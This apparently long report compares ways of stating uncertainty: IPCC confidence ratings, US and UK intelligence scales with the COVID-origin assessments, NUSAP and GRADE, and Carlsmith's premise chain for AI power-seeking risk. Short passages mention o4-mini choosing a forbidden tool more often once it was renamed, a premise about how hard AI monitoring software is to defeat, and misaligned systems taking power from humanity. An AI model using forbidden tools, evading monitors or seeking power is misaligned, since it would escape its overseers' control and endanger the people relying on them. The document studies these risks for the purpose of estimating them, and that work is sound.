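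In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) make the most developed suggestion so far, but it covers only studies that measure what a climate policy achieved after it took effect. They object that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment rather than on a process that others could repeat. They would base the ratings on systematic reviews where these exist, and they set out intermediate steps for topics where they don't. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 Note, is one of the authors, so the proposal is more an attempt to improve the guidance than a rejection of it. In 2017, Mach and colleagues had proposed a bigger change, which was to drop the confidence scale and replace the ratings of evidence and agreement with five levels of "scientific understanding".

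### Faults in the scheme and faults in its use

Anyone who uses the scales for another subject, including AI risk, needs to know which of these problems would carry over. One test is whether a careful team could follow every rule and still mislead its readers.

Stray uses of "likely" and ratings added at the last minute fail that test, so they are faults in how authors used the scheme. A small team with a good editor could avoid both. Uneven use across disciplines is harder to classify. Some authors plainly hadn't absorbed the Note, but it also gives little help with findings about human choices. Low ratings disappear from the summaries partly because of the scheme itself, since the Note reserves low confidence for matters of major concern, and partly because of limited space and pressure from governments. An AI risk report that did the same would tend to drop its least certain premises from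 the summary, and those may matter most to the final number.

The IPCC's scheme is itself ambiguous about what confidence describes. It also uses everyday words for numerical ranges, and readers misjudge those words even when authors apply them perfectly. Printing the numbers beside the words is an easy fix. To address the ambiguity about confidence, US intelligence agencies forbid analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

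Another fault of the scheme is that it has no rule for merging ratings. Janzwood found that authors often combine two findings from a chapter, each with its own rating, into one broader finding with a single rating in the summary, using their judgment to do so.

If the last premise of the toy chain were written as "0.1 (low confidence)", readers might make the mistake that Kause and colleagues observed and move the 0.1 towards the middle. "Probably between 0.01 and 0.5, from one specialist's judgment" is clumsier but harder to misread. Under Dethier's rule, the analyst should lower the 0.8 for the first premise only if they are fairly sure that real monitoring software is harder to defeat than the laboratory version.

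Nested ranges may suit AI estimates better than estimates of climate sensitivity in one respect. Specialists who estimate the risk of catastrophe have usually tried to weigh everything they know, so Harris's complaint about fragments of evidence applies less to their estimates. But somebody would still have to rank the specialists' numbers to decide which belong in the most plausible set, and there are no past catastrophes to check them against.

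## Confidence ratings in intelligence assessments

*Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, bars all US intelligence agencies from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies.

### The American and British scales

Directive 203 gives analysts seven terms for probability. British analysts also have seven, on a "probability yardstick" that appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

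| US term | Range | UK term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
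| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges, unlike the American one, whose ranges meet at their edges. The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments don't rest on numerical data, and a figure like 55% would look too precise. The gaps fit the aim of avoiding false precision, but they leave no term for an exactly even chance. Both scales also differ from the IPCC's. An intelligence analyst in either country would call a 60% chance "likely", while an IPCC author could call it only "more likely than not" or "about as likely as not".

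Under the directive, likelihood refers to an event or development, and confidence refers to the basis for the analyst's judgment about it. Confidence may depend on the analyst's reasoning, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. The directive doesn't define the confidence levels, which in practice are high, moderate and low.

Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) traced the history of these ratings in a paper written in 2019 and released five years later. Most agencies had agreed on the three levels but not on the criteria for them. All looked mainly at the quality of sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Senior officials complained that the statements confused them, so in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence,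 had probability and confidence stated separately in the president's daily briefing. The 2015 directive made this the general rule. The researchers found that the confusion continued and that "moderate" seemed to have become the default. They thought it was time to consider refining or replacing the ratings.

The British scheme gives more guidance. Analysts rate their confidence after assessing the information behind a judgment, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a statement of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. The rating can also indicate how easily the judgment might change. The guidance does not prohibit stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence.

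Both countries also ask analysts to give some account of what their judgments are based on. American analysts must distinguish the intelligence they hold from their assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* asks analysts to separate judgments based on information from those based only on assumptions. But neither country's rules distinguish a calculation from an opinion.

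### Opposed conclusions about COVID-19

In 2021 President Biden ordered a review of the origins of COVID-19. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* gives the intelligence agencies' conclusions, and its *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* gives them at greater length. Two agencies have since publicly taken a side.

| Date | Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
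| August 2021 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural exposure to an animal | Low |
| August 2021 | One agency, evidently the FBI | Laboratory-associated incident | Moderate |
| August 2021 | Three agencies | No conclusion | None given |
| February 2023 | Department of Energy | Laboratory leak | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA | Research-related | Low |

These conclusions may be closer than they look. The agencies mostly called one origin "most likely", which only ranks the explanations and is not one of the directive's seven terms. If there are two possible origins, "most likely" means a probability above 50%. An agency that put a natural origin at 55% and one that put a laboratory origin at 60% would be only 15 percentage points apart, but would appear on opposite sides of the table. The FBI's moderate confidence also does not mean that it assigned a higher probability than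 the agencies with low confidence did.

The 2021 summary also broke the rule against stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. In it, most agencies judged with low confidence that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered". The body of the longer assessment repeats the finding and the low confidence but omits "probably", so someone who reads only that passage can't tell whether the analysts meant 60% or 95%.

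The analysts said they had low confidence about the origin because the available information did little to distinguish between the hypotheses and because there were plausible arguments for the other side. The first reason concerns how well supported the judgment is, but the second is also a reason to lower the probability itself. This illustrates the National Intelligence University's complaint that the same factors affect both the likelihood and confidence ratings.

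Analysts who favoured a natural origin for COVID-19 pointed to earlier outbreaks that began in animals, and to the many hunters, farmers and traders who handle wildlife. Those who favoured a laboratory origin emphasised risky coronavirus research and inadequate safety precautions at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They also noted that the first recorded clusters were all in Wuhan. ODNI attributed the split largely to differences in how agencies weighed the same reports, publications and gaps in the evidence.

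### How the press reported the ratings

The Energy Department's position became public in February 2023, when the Wall Street Journal reported on a classified document. KFF Health News' *Energy Department Shifts Assessment On Covid Origins To ‘Likely’ Lab Leak* collects the resulting headlines. The Journal and the New York Times kept "most likely" in their headlines but mentioned "low confidence" only in the articles. NBC's headline kept "low confidence" but changed the likelihood to "may have". IPCC authors made a similar change in Kause and colleagues' survey.

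At the other extreme, Hiltzik's (2023) newspaper column *Contrary to latest claims, there's still not a speck of evidence* mentioned the low confidence and dismissed the laboratory theory as a "zombie". Low confidence generally means that the information is scant, questionable or fragmented, as Down To Earth's *Devil in the details* explained. It doesn't mean that there is no evidence.

In June 2023 ODNI (2023) released a report that named the FBI and the Energy Department as favouring a laboratory incident but, as ProPublica noticed, left out their confidence levels. The Los Angeles Times' *COVID-19 origins remain a mystery, declassified report shows* (2023) merged the two agencies' ratings into "low-to-moderate confidence" that the theory was possible. But every agency considered a laboratory origin plausible, and only these two thought it the most likely explanation.

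In January 2025 the CIA assessed with low confidence that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one, and added that both remained plausible (CBS News, *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*). The agency had reanalysed existing intelligence and had no new intelligence. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the conclusion without mentioning the low confidence and called for China to face consequences. The CIA's new director, John Ratcliffe, also left out the low confidence in the remarks to Fox News that Newsday quoted. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) has the subtitle "The True Origins of Covid-19", which omits both the confidence and the likelihood. Stating the two in separate sentences would hardly have prevented these omissions, since a politician or headline writer can drop a separate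 sentence even more easily.

Some of the confusion began inside government. The Journal had presented the Energy Department's position as a change based on new intelligence, but internal emails in U.S. Right to Know's *Energy Department’s lab-leak pivot likely not driven by new intelligence, records suggest* suggest that the department was clarifying a 2021 view that the published summary had reported as undecided. One official wrote that "we clearly traded too much clarity for brevity".

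An estimate can depend heavily on how analysts divide up the possibilities, as an earlier document shows. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory placed "equal weight" on three scenarios in May 2020: a natural emergence, the accidental release of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the accidental release of a modified one. If equal weight meant equal probability, a laboratory origin had a two-thirds chance. If the analysts had treated the two laboratory scenarios as one, the same rule would have given a laboratory origin a one-half chance. Peirce's objection to turning ignorance into equal chances applies here too.

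Outsiders still can't check most of the ratings against the evidence. A CIA officer testified in 2026 that managers had altered or suppressed analysts' findings that favoured a laboratory leak as the origin of COVID-19. The agency dismissed the testimony as "dishonest political theater". Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that in November 2026 a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could not release more of the records.

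### Three kinds of confidence

CBS News took the CIA's low confidence to suggest that the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. Those are different problems, and further investigation might solve one but not another. In 2018 Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, argued that a single confidence level hides three separate things:

- The reliability of the available evidence is how far a judgment rests on knowledge of the particular case and not on the analyst's prior assumptions.
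- The range of reasonable opinion is how widely sensible people could differ about the right probability.
- Responsiveness to new information is how far the estimate could move if analysts kept working, given the time and resources they have.

An estimate can deserve high confidence in one of these senses and low confidence in another. For example, an estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China within a decade relies heavily on speculation, and reasonable people will disagree about it, so it deserves low confidence in the first two senses. It deserves high confidence in the third because another month of study would probably not change it much.

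Friedman and Zeckhauser use two presidential decisions to show why likelihood and confidence should be stated separately. In one, from 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. Hayden nevertheless gave the judgment low confidence, because analysts could not find the programme's other parts. The reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so Bush could wait, and he decided not to strike.

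In autumn 2010 intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Obama first asked for more information. By spring 2011 the officials had run out of practical ways to get it, and each week of delay raised the risk that the compound's occupants would leave. Obama ordered a raid. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the evidence was no more conclusive than before and officials still disagreed, but further work was no longer likely to change the estimate.

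Their first experiment tested whether officials respond to all three kinds of confidence. In August 2016, 223 national security professionals at the National War College read scenarios proposing a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each scenario gave one of two probabilities, chosen at random and 15 percentage points apart (60% or 75% for the hostage rescue). It also described the evidence as plentiful or scarce, the analysts' disagreement as minimal or significant, and the estimate as likely or unlikely to change with more work. Participants rated four statements on a seven-point scale, including statements about whether to approve the proposal and whether to gather more information first.

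Each of the four factors had a statistically significant effect on at least two of the four ratings. Probability, disagreement and responsiveness all affected support for acting, while the effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness had its largest effect, by a factor of two, on whether to gather more information. The average support for doing so was:

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
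|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement made officials more inclined to wait when more work could not change the estimate, but made no significant difference when it could. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, but it is hard to see what officials would gain by waiting if nobody expected to learn anything.

In the second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each answered ten questions about politics in 2016, such as whether Britain would formally leave the European Union by the end of the year. They gave a probability and then rated each kind of confidence on a five-point scale. Only 17% of the answers had the same rating for all three, and in 25% the ratings differed by at least three points. The differences were systematic. For example, when people estimated Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the presidency,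 they said that they had unusually plentiful evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that there was unusually wide room for disagreement.

The participants could therefore tell the three ideas apart without training. The experiment didn't test whether their ratings were accurate, for instance whether the estimates they expected to change actually changed more.

### Is a second rating necessary?

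Many decision theorists would object that a confidence rating adds nothing to a probability when the event can happen only once. Suppose a successful hostage rescue is worth 100 points, a raid on an empty compound is worth −100, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the hostages are there with probability p, the expected value of the raid is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which is 20 points when p is 60%.

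Now suppose an adviser isn't sure of the 60%, and thinks the right figure could equally well be 40% or 80%. The raid would be worth −20 points at 40% and 60 points at 80%, which again averages 20. The 60% already accounts for the adviser's doubt about the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this as the standard view, and note that most decision theorists consider it a mistake to treat an uncertain 60% differently from a firm one.

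The argument depends on the event happening only once. A fair coin has a 25% chance of landing heads twice in a row. The engineer's untested device also has a 50% chance of working the first time, but by Laplace's rule a success would raise the next estimate to two-thirds, so the chance of two successes is one-third. There is no second trial after a catastrophe that ends civilisation, so this exception has little relevance to AI estimates.

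The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who began writing in the late 1970s about resilience, or how stable a probability is as new information comes in. The philosopher James Joyce argued in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) that the weight of evidence tends to show up in this stability rather than in the probability itself. Resilience makes Keynes's idea of weight useful in practice because it helps people decide whether to wait for more information.

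Suppose two reports each give a 60% chance that the hostages are in the compound, and the commander could watch it for another day. Watching would leave the first report's estimate at 60% but move the second's to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability.

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 60% | 60% |
| Estimate after a day | 60% | 90% or 30% |
| Value of raiding now | 20 | 20 |
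| Value of waiting and then deciding | 20 | 40 |

Under the second report, the commander would raid at 90%, which is worth 80 points, and call off the raid at 30%, which is worth zero, for an average of 40. If waiting a day loses 10 points because the rebels may move the hostages, the commander should raid at once under the first report and wait under the second. A company that can postpone the release of an AI system is in a similar position. Knowing that a month of testing could halve or double a risk estimate would help it more than the words "low confidence".

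Resilience also limits which pairs of likelihood and confidence ratings make sense. A consistent analyst's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, or they should change it now. An analyst who is 97% sure can therefore expect at most a 6% chance that new evidence will lower the figure to 50% or below. The National Intelligence University's researchers call it nonsensical to judge with low confidence that a country will "almost certainly" invade tomorrow. They are nearly right if confidence means resilience. But Hayden made a similar judgment about al-Kibar, and it made sense because by low confidence he meant that he had little direct evidence.

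The same arithmetic applies to small probabilities. An analyst who believes the toy chain's 4% estimate can assign at most an 8% chance that new evidence will raise it to 50% or more, but up to a 50% chance that new evidence will at least double it.

The reply based on resilience fails if the commander has to decide tonight. Nobody can watch the compound for another day, and the raid is worth 20 points under either report, so the commander should make the same choice. Someone might still refuse to risk lives on thin evidence, and Friedman and Zeckhauser note that many people think it wrong for governments to cause harm without concrete justification. That is an ethical reason to treat the reports differently, but it doesn't make the hostages less likely to be there.

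A confidence rating can still affect tonight's decision if the commander has more than one estimate. Suppose one agency gives 60% because 60 of 100 similar tips proved correct, and another gives 20% because one of five did. If the tips are comparable and the agencies counted different ones, the combined record is 61 out of 105, or 58%, and the raid is worth trying. If instead the 60% came from three tips out of five and the 20% from 20 out of 100, the combined figure is 22%, and the commander should call it off. Both cases have the same two probabilities, so the commander can't choose correctly without knowing how much evidence supports each.

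## NUSAP and GRADE, two ways to grade the support behind a number

NUSAP is a notation that records a number together with how well supported it is. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz set it out in 1990 for science that informs government policy. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. In a Dutch estimate of how much solvent evaporated from paint in 1998, for example, the numeral is 52, the unit is kilotonnes and the spread is ±15%. The assessment is an expert's judgment of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree is a set of scores for how people arrived at it. An ordinary error bar gives only the spread, which can be narrow even when the method was poor or nobody knew much about the subject.

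Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992) developed codes for grading numbers that range from statistically sound estimates to informed guesses. They also proposed simple rules for carrying the codes through a calculation, so that the result gets a quality grade too. The IPCC has no such rules for combining its ratings.

### Scoring a number's pedigree

Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, used the following matrix to score the inputs to the paint estimate. "Proxy" means how closely the measured quantity matches the one the analyst wants to know.

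| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Large sample of direct measurements | Best available practice | Compared with independent measurements of the same variable |
| 3 | Good measure | Small sample of direct measurements | Reliable and commonly accepted | Compared with independent measurements of a closely related variable |
| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, but experts only partly agree that it is reliable | Compared with measurements that are not independent |
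| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary, with unknown reliability | Weak or indirect check |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

The second column, empirical basis, records whether a number was measured (3 or 4), modelled (2) or judged (0 or 1). Neither the IPCC nor the intelligence agencies have a label for this distinction. The other columns record how much support the number has. Careful readings from an airport thermometer would score 4 for empirical basis, but they may be a weak proxy for the temperature inside a nearby greenhouse.

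Adding the four scores and dividing by 16 gives the input's "strength", which runs from 0 to 1.

### The Dutch paint estimate

The Dutch government tracks these solvents, known as volatile organic compounds (VOCs), because it has a policy of reducing them. For the yearly figure, a paint producers' organisation supplies sales figures for five sectors, and the national statistics office supplies the total amount of imported paint. Analysts then assume an average VOC content for the imported paint and a split across the sectors. Experts guess the amount of thinner that users add to the paint.

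The researchers interviewed experts about each input, beginning with a warning about common biases such as overconfidence. The experts discussed the input's strengths and weaknesses, scored its pedigree and only then gave a probability distribution for its value. The interviews turned up five disputable assumptions, 15 sources of error and four possible sources of motivational bias. These are some of the scores:

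| Input | Proxy | Empirical | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Paint sales to industry | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| VOC content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thinner used in industry | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thinner used in do-it-yourself painting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

In a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer then picked a value for each input from the experts' distributions, calculated the total, and repeated this many times. The ±15% spread covers 95% of the totals, from about 44 to 60 kilotonnes. The analysis also showed what share of the variation came from each input.

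Van der Sluijs and colleagues plotted that share against pedigree strength in a "diagnostic diagram". An input's height shows how much it contributes to the uncertainty in the result, and inputs with weaker pedigrees lie further to the right. Inputs in the top right corner are the most worrying, because they contribute a lot of uncertainty and have weak support. A weak input at the bottom does little harm, because the result hardly depends on it. An influential input with a strong pedigree is also less worrying, because its spread probably reflects real variation rather than ignorance.

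The thinner used in do-it-yourself painting was the weakest input, but the diagram showed that the VOC content of imported paint was the most problematic. It also showed a problem with the thinner used in industry, but not with the thinner used in three other sectors, which had the same pedigree scores. Two other problems were that the import figures overlapped with the sales figures and left out small shipments. Somebody with money to improve the estimate should therefore test samples of imported paint before refining the sales statistics. The estimate remained 52 kilotonnes, ±15%.

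The height of a weak input is also somewhat suspect, because it depends on a distribution supplied by experts who know little about that input. In *Uncertainty management in complex models*, van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002) raise a related problem with TIMER, an energy model that the IPCC used for emissions scenarios and that has about 300 inputs. When the theory and data behind an input are poor, the model may represent it badly, and the input might matter more in a better version of the model. Their example is the input for nuclear fuel depletion, which had a very weak pedigree but only a moderate effect on the results.

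### Scoring assumptions

A premise in an AI risk estimate is often more like an assumption than a measurement. For a Dutch report on environmental trends, van der Sluijs and colleagues made a separate matrix for assumptions, with scores from 0 to 2. It covers how plausible the assumption is, whether other experts and interested parties would make the same one, how many alternatives the analyst could have chosen, and whether the choice depended on limited time or money or on the analyst's own views and interests.

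The researchers found 24 assumptions in one of that report's calculations, which projected deaths and hospital admissions from ozone. One of the weakest was that all the uncertainty came from a single number, the extra risk to people exposed to ozone. The analysts' choice of which uncertainties to count was therefore one of the least reliable parts of the calculation. But the experts relied on judgment throughout to rank the assumptions, estimating how much each one mattered as well as how well supported it was, because testing an assumption often means building a new model.

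A full NUSAP exercise takes a lot of work, but PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, says one person can also do a "back of the envelope" version.

### How GRADE works

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating how certain the medical evidence about a treatment is, separately from how large the treatment's effect is. *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) recommends summary tables that show both for each important outcome. A drug can appear to have a large effect even when the certainty is low, and good trials can establish with high certainty that a drug does almost nothing.

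Reviewers first decide which claim they will rate, a step covered in *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They might rate their certainty that a drug has any benefit, or that the benefit is large enough to matter to patients. Making this choice explicit avoids the IPCC's ambiguity about what a confidence level describes.

There are four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, give the details). Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

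| Problem | What it means |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies could have distorted their results |
| Inconsistency | The studies' results differ, and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The studies' patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes differ from those in question |
| Imprecision | The studies are too small to pin down the effect |
| Publication bias | Researchers may have left unwelcome results unpublished |

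A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Reviewers can also raise a rating, for instance if the effect is very large or increases with the dose.

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Doctors can widen the valve by surgery or with an instrument passed through a blood vessel, and patients want to know which will better protect them from long-term heart failure symptoms. A review found six randomised trials with 458 patients, but none had measured long-term symptoms. Instead, they had measured the area of the valve opening after 30 months, because patients with larger openings generally have fewer symptoms. On average, the opening was 0.13 cm² larger after one procedure than after the other, with a 95% interval from 0.09 cm² smaller to 0.35 cm² larger.

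| Step | Certainty |
|---|---|
| The evidence comes from randomised trials | High |
| Valve area stands in for symptoms (indirectness) | Moderate |
| The interval is wide (imprecision) | Low |
| The trials' results differ (inconsistency) | Very low |

The reviewers found that the procedures differ little or not at all in their effect on symptoms. Lowering the certainty three times left that finding unchanged but reduced how far a patient should rely on it.

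### When a study only resembles the case of interest

Indirectness is the problem most relevant to AI, because laboratory tests of AI systems are nearly always proxies for something else. In GRADE, whether evidence is direct depends on the question as well as the study. For example, researchers in Norway, Poland and Sweden randomly invited some of more than 84,000 people to have a colonoscopy, and many of those invited didn't have one. The invitations reduced colorectal cancer by 18%. This is direct evidence for a health minister deciding whether to send invitations, but indirect evidence for a patient who wants to know what having a colonoscopy would do. An analysis of Norwegians who did have one estimated a 45% reduction, but with a higher risk of bias.

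Guyatt and colleagues decide whether a mismatch should lower the rating by asking how likely it is to change the effect substantially. They consider this unlikely for differences between patients, such as age, because treatments usually have similar relative effects in different groups. They are much warier of surrogates, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, because treatments that improve a surrogate have often failed to help patients. How much a surrogate lowers the rating depends on how closely it is linked to that outcome. In people with kidney failure, blood calcium is a very indirect guide to broken bones and lowers the rating by two levels, while bone density is a better guide and may lower it by only one.

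Indirect evidence can still be better than direct evidence. Some patients on dialysis need a new heart valve, and a mechanical one requires long-term treatment with drugs that prevent clotting. Observational studies of these patients gave only very low certainty about bleeding, so the reviewers used five randomised trials of warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, in other kinds of patients. Warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding in those trials. The reviewers lowered the certainty of this evidence by one level for indirectness, which left it at moderate. By the same reasoning, a careful test of an AI system in a setting similar to the real one could tell us more than poorly conducted observation in the real setting.

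Evidence can also become indirect as the world changes. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19. The omicron variant then spread, and in laboratory tests the drugs were much less effective at neutralising it. An expert panel judged the trials very indirect evidence by then, and recommended strongly against the drugs. The panel lowered its estimate of the benefit as well as its certainty, because the laboratory tests showed which way the effect had changed. Dethier's rule for the IPCC makes the same distinction.

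Sometimes a bias doesn't require lowering the certainty rating because its direction is known. In trials comparing sunitinib with interferon-alfa for kidney cancer, patients who did badly on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib or a similar drug. Switching could only have narrowed the difference between the groups, and the sunitinib group still did better, so Guyatt and colleagues see no reason to lower the rating for the conclusion that sunitinib is superior.

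### Agreement between raters

Ratings are of limited use if they depend mainly on who makes them. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 10 research-methods students and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. After two training exercises, each person gave an overall impression and then worked through the GRADE criteria. Inter-rater reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.31 for the students' first impressions and 0.27 for the working group's. With GRADE it rose to 0.66 and 0.72. Everyone used GRADE second, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the evidence twice. The working group members were no more consistent than the students when they relied on intuition, which suggests that the procedure helped more than experience did.

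Results were less encouraging in *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), where two experienced reviewers independently applied GRADE to three of the team's own reviews. The decimals below are kappa scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The percentages show how often the two reviewers agreed where kappa could not be calculated because one of them always gave the same answer.

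| Review | Risk of bias | Consistency | Directness | Precision | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchiolitis | 0.41 | 0.84 | 41% | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Torn shoulder tendons | 33% | 0.37 | 100% | 0.19 | 58% |
| Pain after hip fracture | 0.06 | 0.79 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The perfect scores for directness are less impressive than they look, because the reviewers considered only whether the outcome was a surrogate and whether the studies compared treatments head to head. They didn't assess whether the patients resembled those of interest, because the published guidance conflicted on whether to consider this. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* describes overall agreement across several studies of GRADE as fair to substantial, and indirectness as the criterion that requires the most judgment. It also cites a study in which raters were most consistent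 about imprecision and risk of bias, two of the criteria that Hartling's reviewers had the most trouble with.

The evidence about NUSAP is thinner. In 2001, 19 experts in three groups discussed inputs to the TIMER model and then scored them individually. Scores were closer within groups than between them, sometimes much closer, which Van der Sluijs and colleagues attributed to the discussion. Agreement within a group is therefore poor evidence that independent raters would agree. Experts who rated themselves highly competent also disagreed about some inputs, which the researchers attributed to a lack of knowledge in the field about those inputs. The experts may also have disagreed because they interpreted the matrix differently.

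Averaging hides such disagreements. Most inputs to TIMER ended up with a strength between 0.3 and 0.6, partly because high and low scores cancelled out. The researchers also drew "kite diagrams", which show the lowest and highest scores on each criterion.

### Whether ratings change readers' trust

In 2021, Claudia Schneider and colleagues tested how the public responds to quality ratings. In two online experiments, more than 2,000 Americans saw a graphic about how well eye protection prevents the spread of COVID-19. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less, and thought eye protection less effective, than people who saw no rating. A "high quality" label made no significant difference compared with no label.

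People therefore seem to assume that evidence is good unless someone tells them otherwise. If that carries over to AI, readers who see "4% risk" with no rating of the evidence will probably trust it more than they should. The low rating also changed how effective people thought eye protection was, much as lower confidence changed the probabilities that IPCC authors assigned to "likely".

### Which method suits a chain of premises

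NUSAP fits a calculation with several inputs more naturally, because it rates each input separately and has a score for a guess. GRADE rates all the evidence about one outcome together, and its starting levels are designed for studies of a treatment's effects. It has no obvious starting level for a specialist's estimate of 0.1 for the last premise of the toy chain.

GRADE handles tests that only resemble the case of interest better than NUSAP does. NUSAP scores this resemblance under "proxy", but averaging lets good scores elsewhere make up for a bad one. An input that scored 4 for empirical basis, method and validation but 0 for proxy would have a strength of 12/16, or 0.75. That is higher than the figure for Dutch paint sales to industry, even though the input has no clear relation to what the analyst wants to know. In GRADE, a flawless set of trials with a very indirect outcome would normally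 be rated no higher than "low". The toy chain's 80 successes in 100 laboratory trials would also benefit from NUSAP's averaging, because they are good measurements but a doubtful proxy. Anyone who uses NUSAP for AI should therefore publish the separate scores, or at least the lowest one.

GRADE's question about whether a mismatch matters can also apply to AI tests. In *PropensityBench*, merely renaming the forbidden tool made o4-mini choose it far more often. This is a good reason to expect different results outside the laboratory and to lower the rating.

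It is harder to say by how much. Medical reviewers distrust surrogates because many have failed in later trials. No catastrophe has shown which AI tests predict one, so analysts have to reason from how the systems work. Guyatt and colleagues consider that kind of reasoning less secure even in medicine.

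## A misalignment estimate annotated premise by premise

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The paper multiplies the probabilities of six premises to estimate the chance that misaligned AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and cause an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. It became the usual example of a premise chain for AI.

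The chain is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. It makes and carries out plans, and has a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
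|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
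| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In a note from May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed.

Carlsmith calls his numbers subjective and unstable, wants readers to hold them "very lightly", and admits that the premises are too vague for a prediction market. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Using low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also worried that his friends and colleagues were mostly people already concerned about AI. He therefore discloses both the likelihood and its basis, which is his own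 judgment throughout. He describes his confidence in words, but only for the estimate as a whole, so the 65% for timelines and the 65% for high-impact failures look equally well supported.

### The annotated chain

Two groups have given their own numbers for the same premises. Twelve reviewers, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, wrote responses to the paper, though not all answered every question. In 2023 the company Good Judgment collected estimates from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform and updated their answers a final time.

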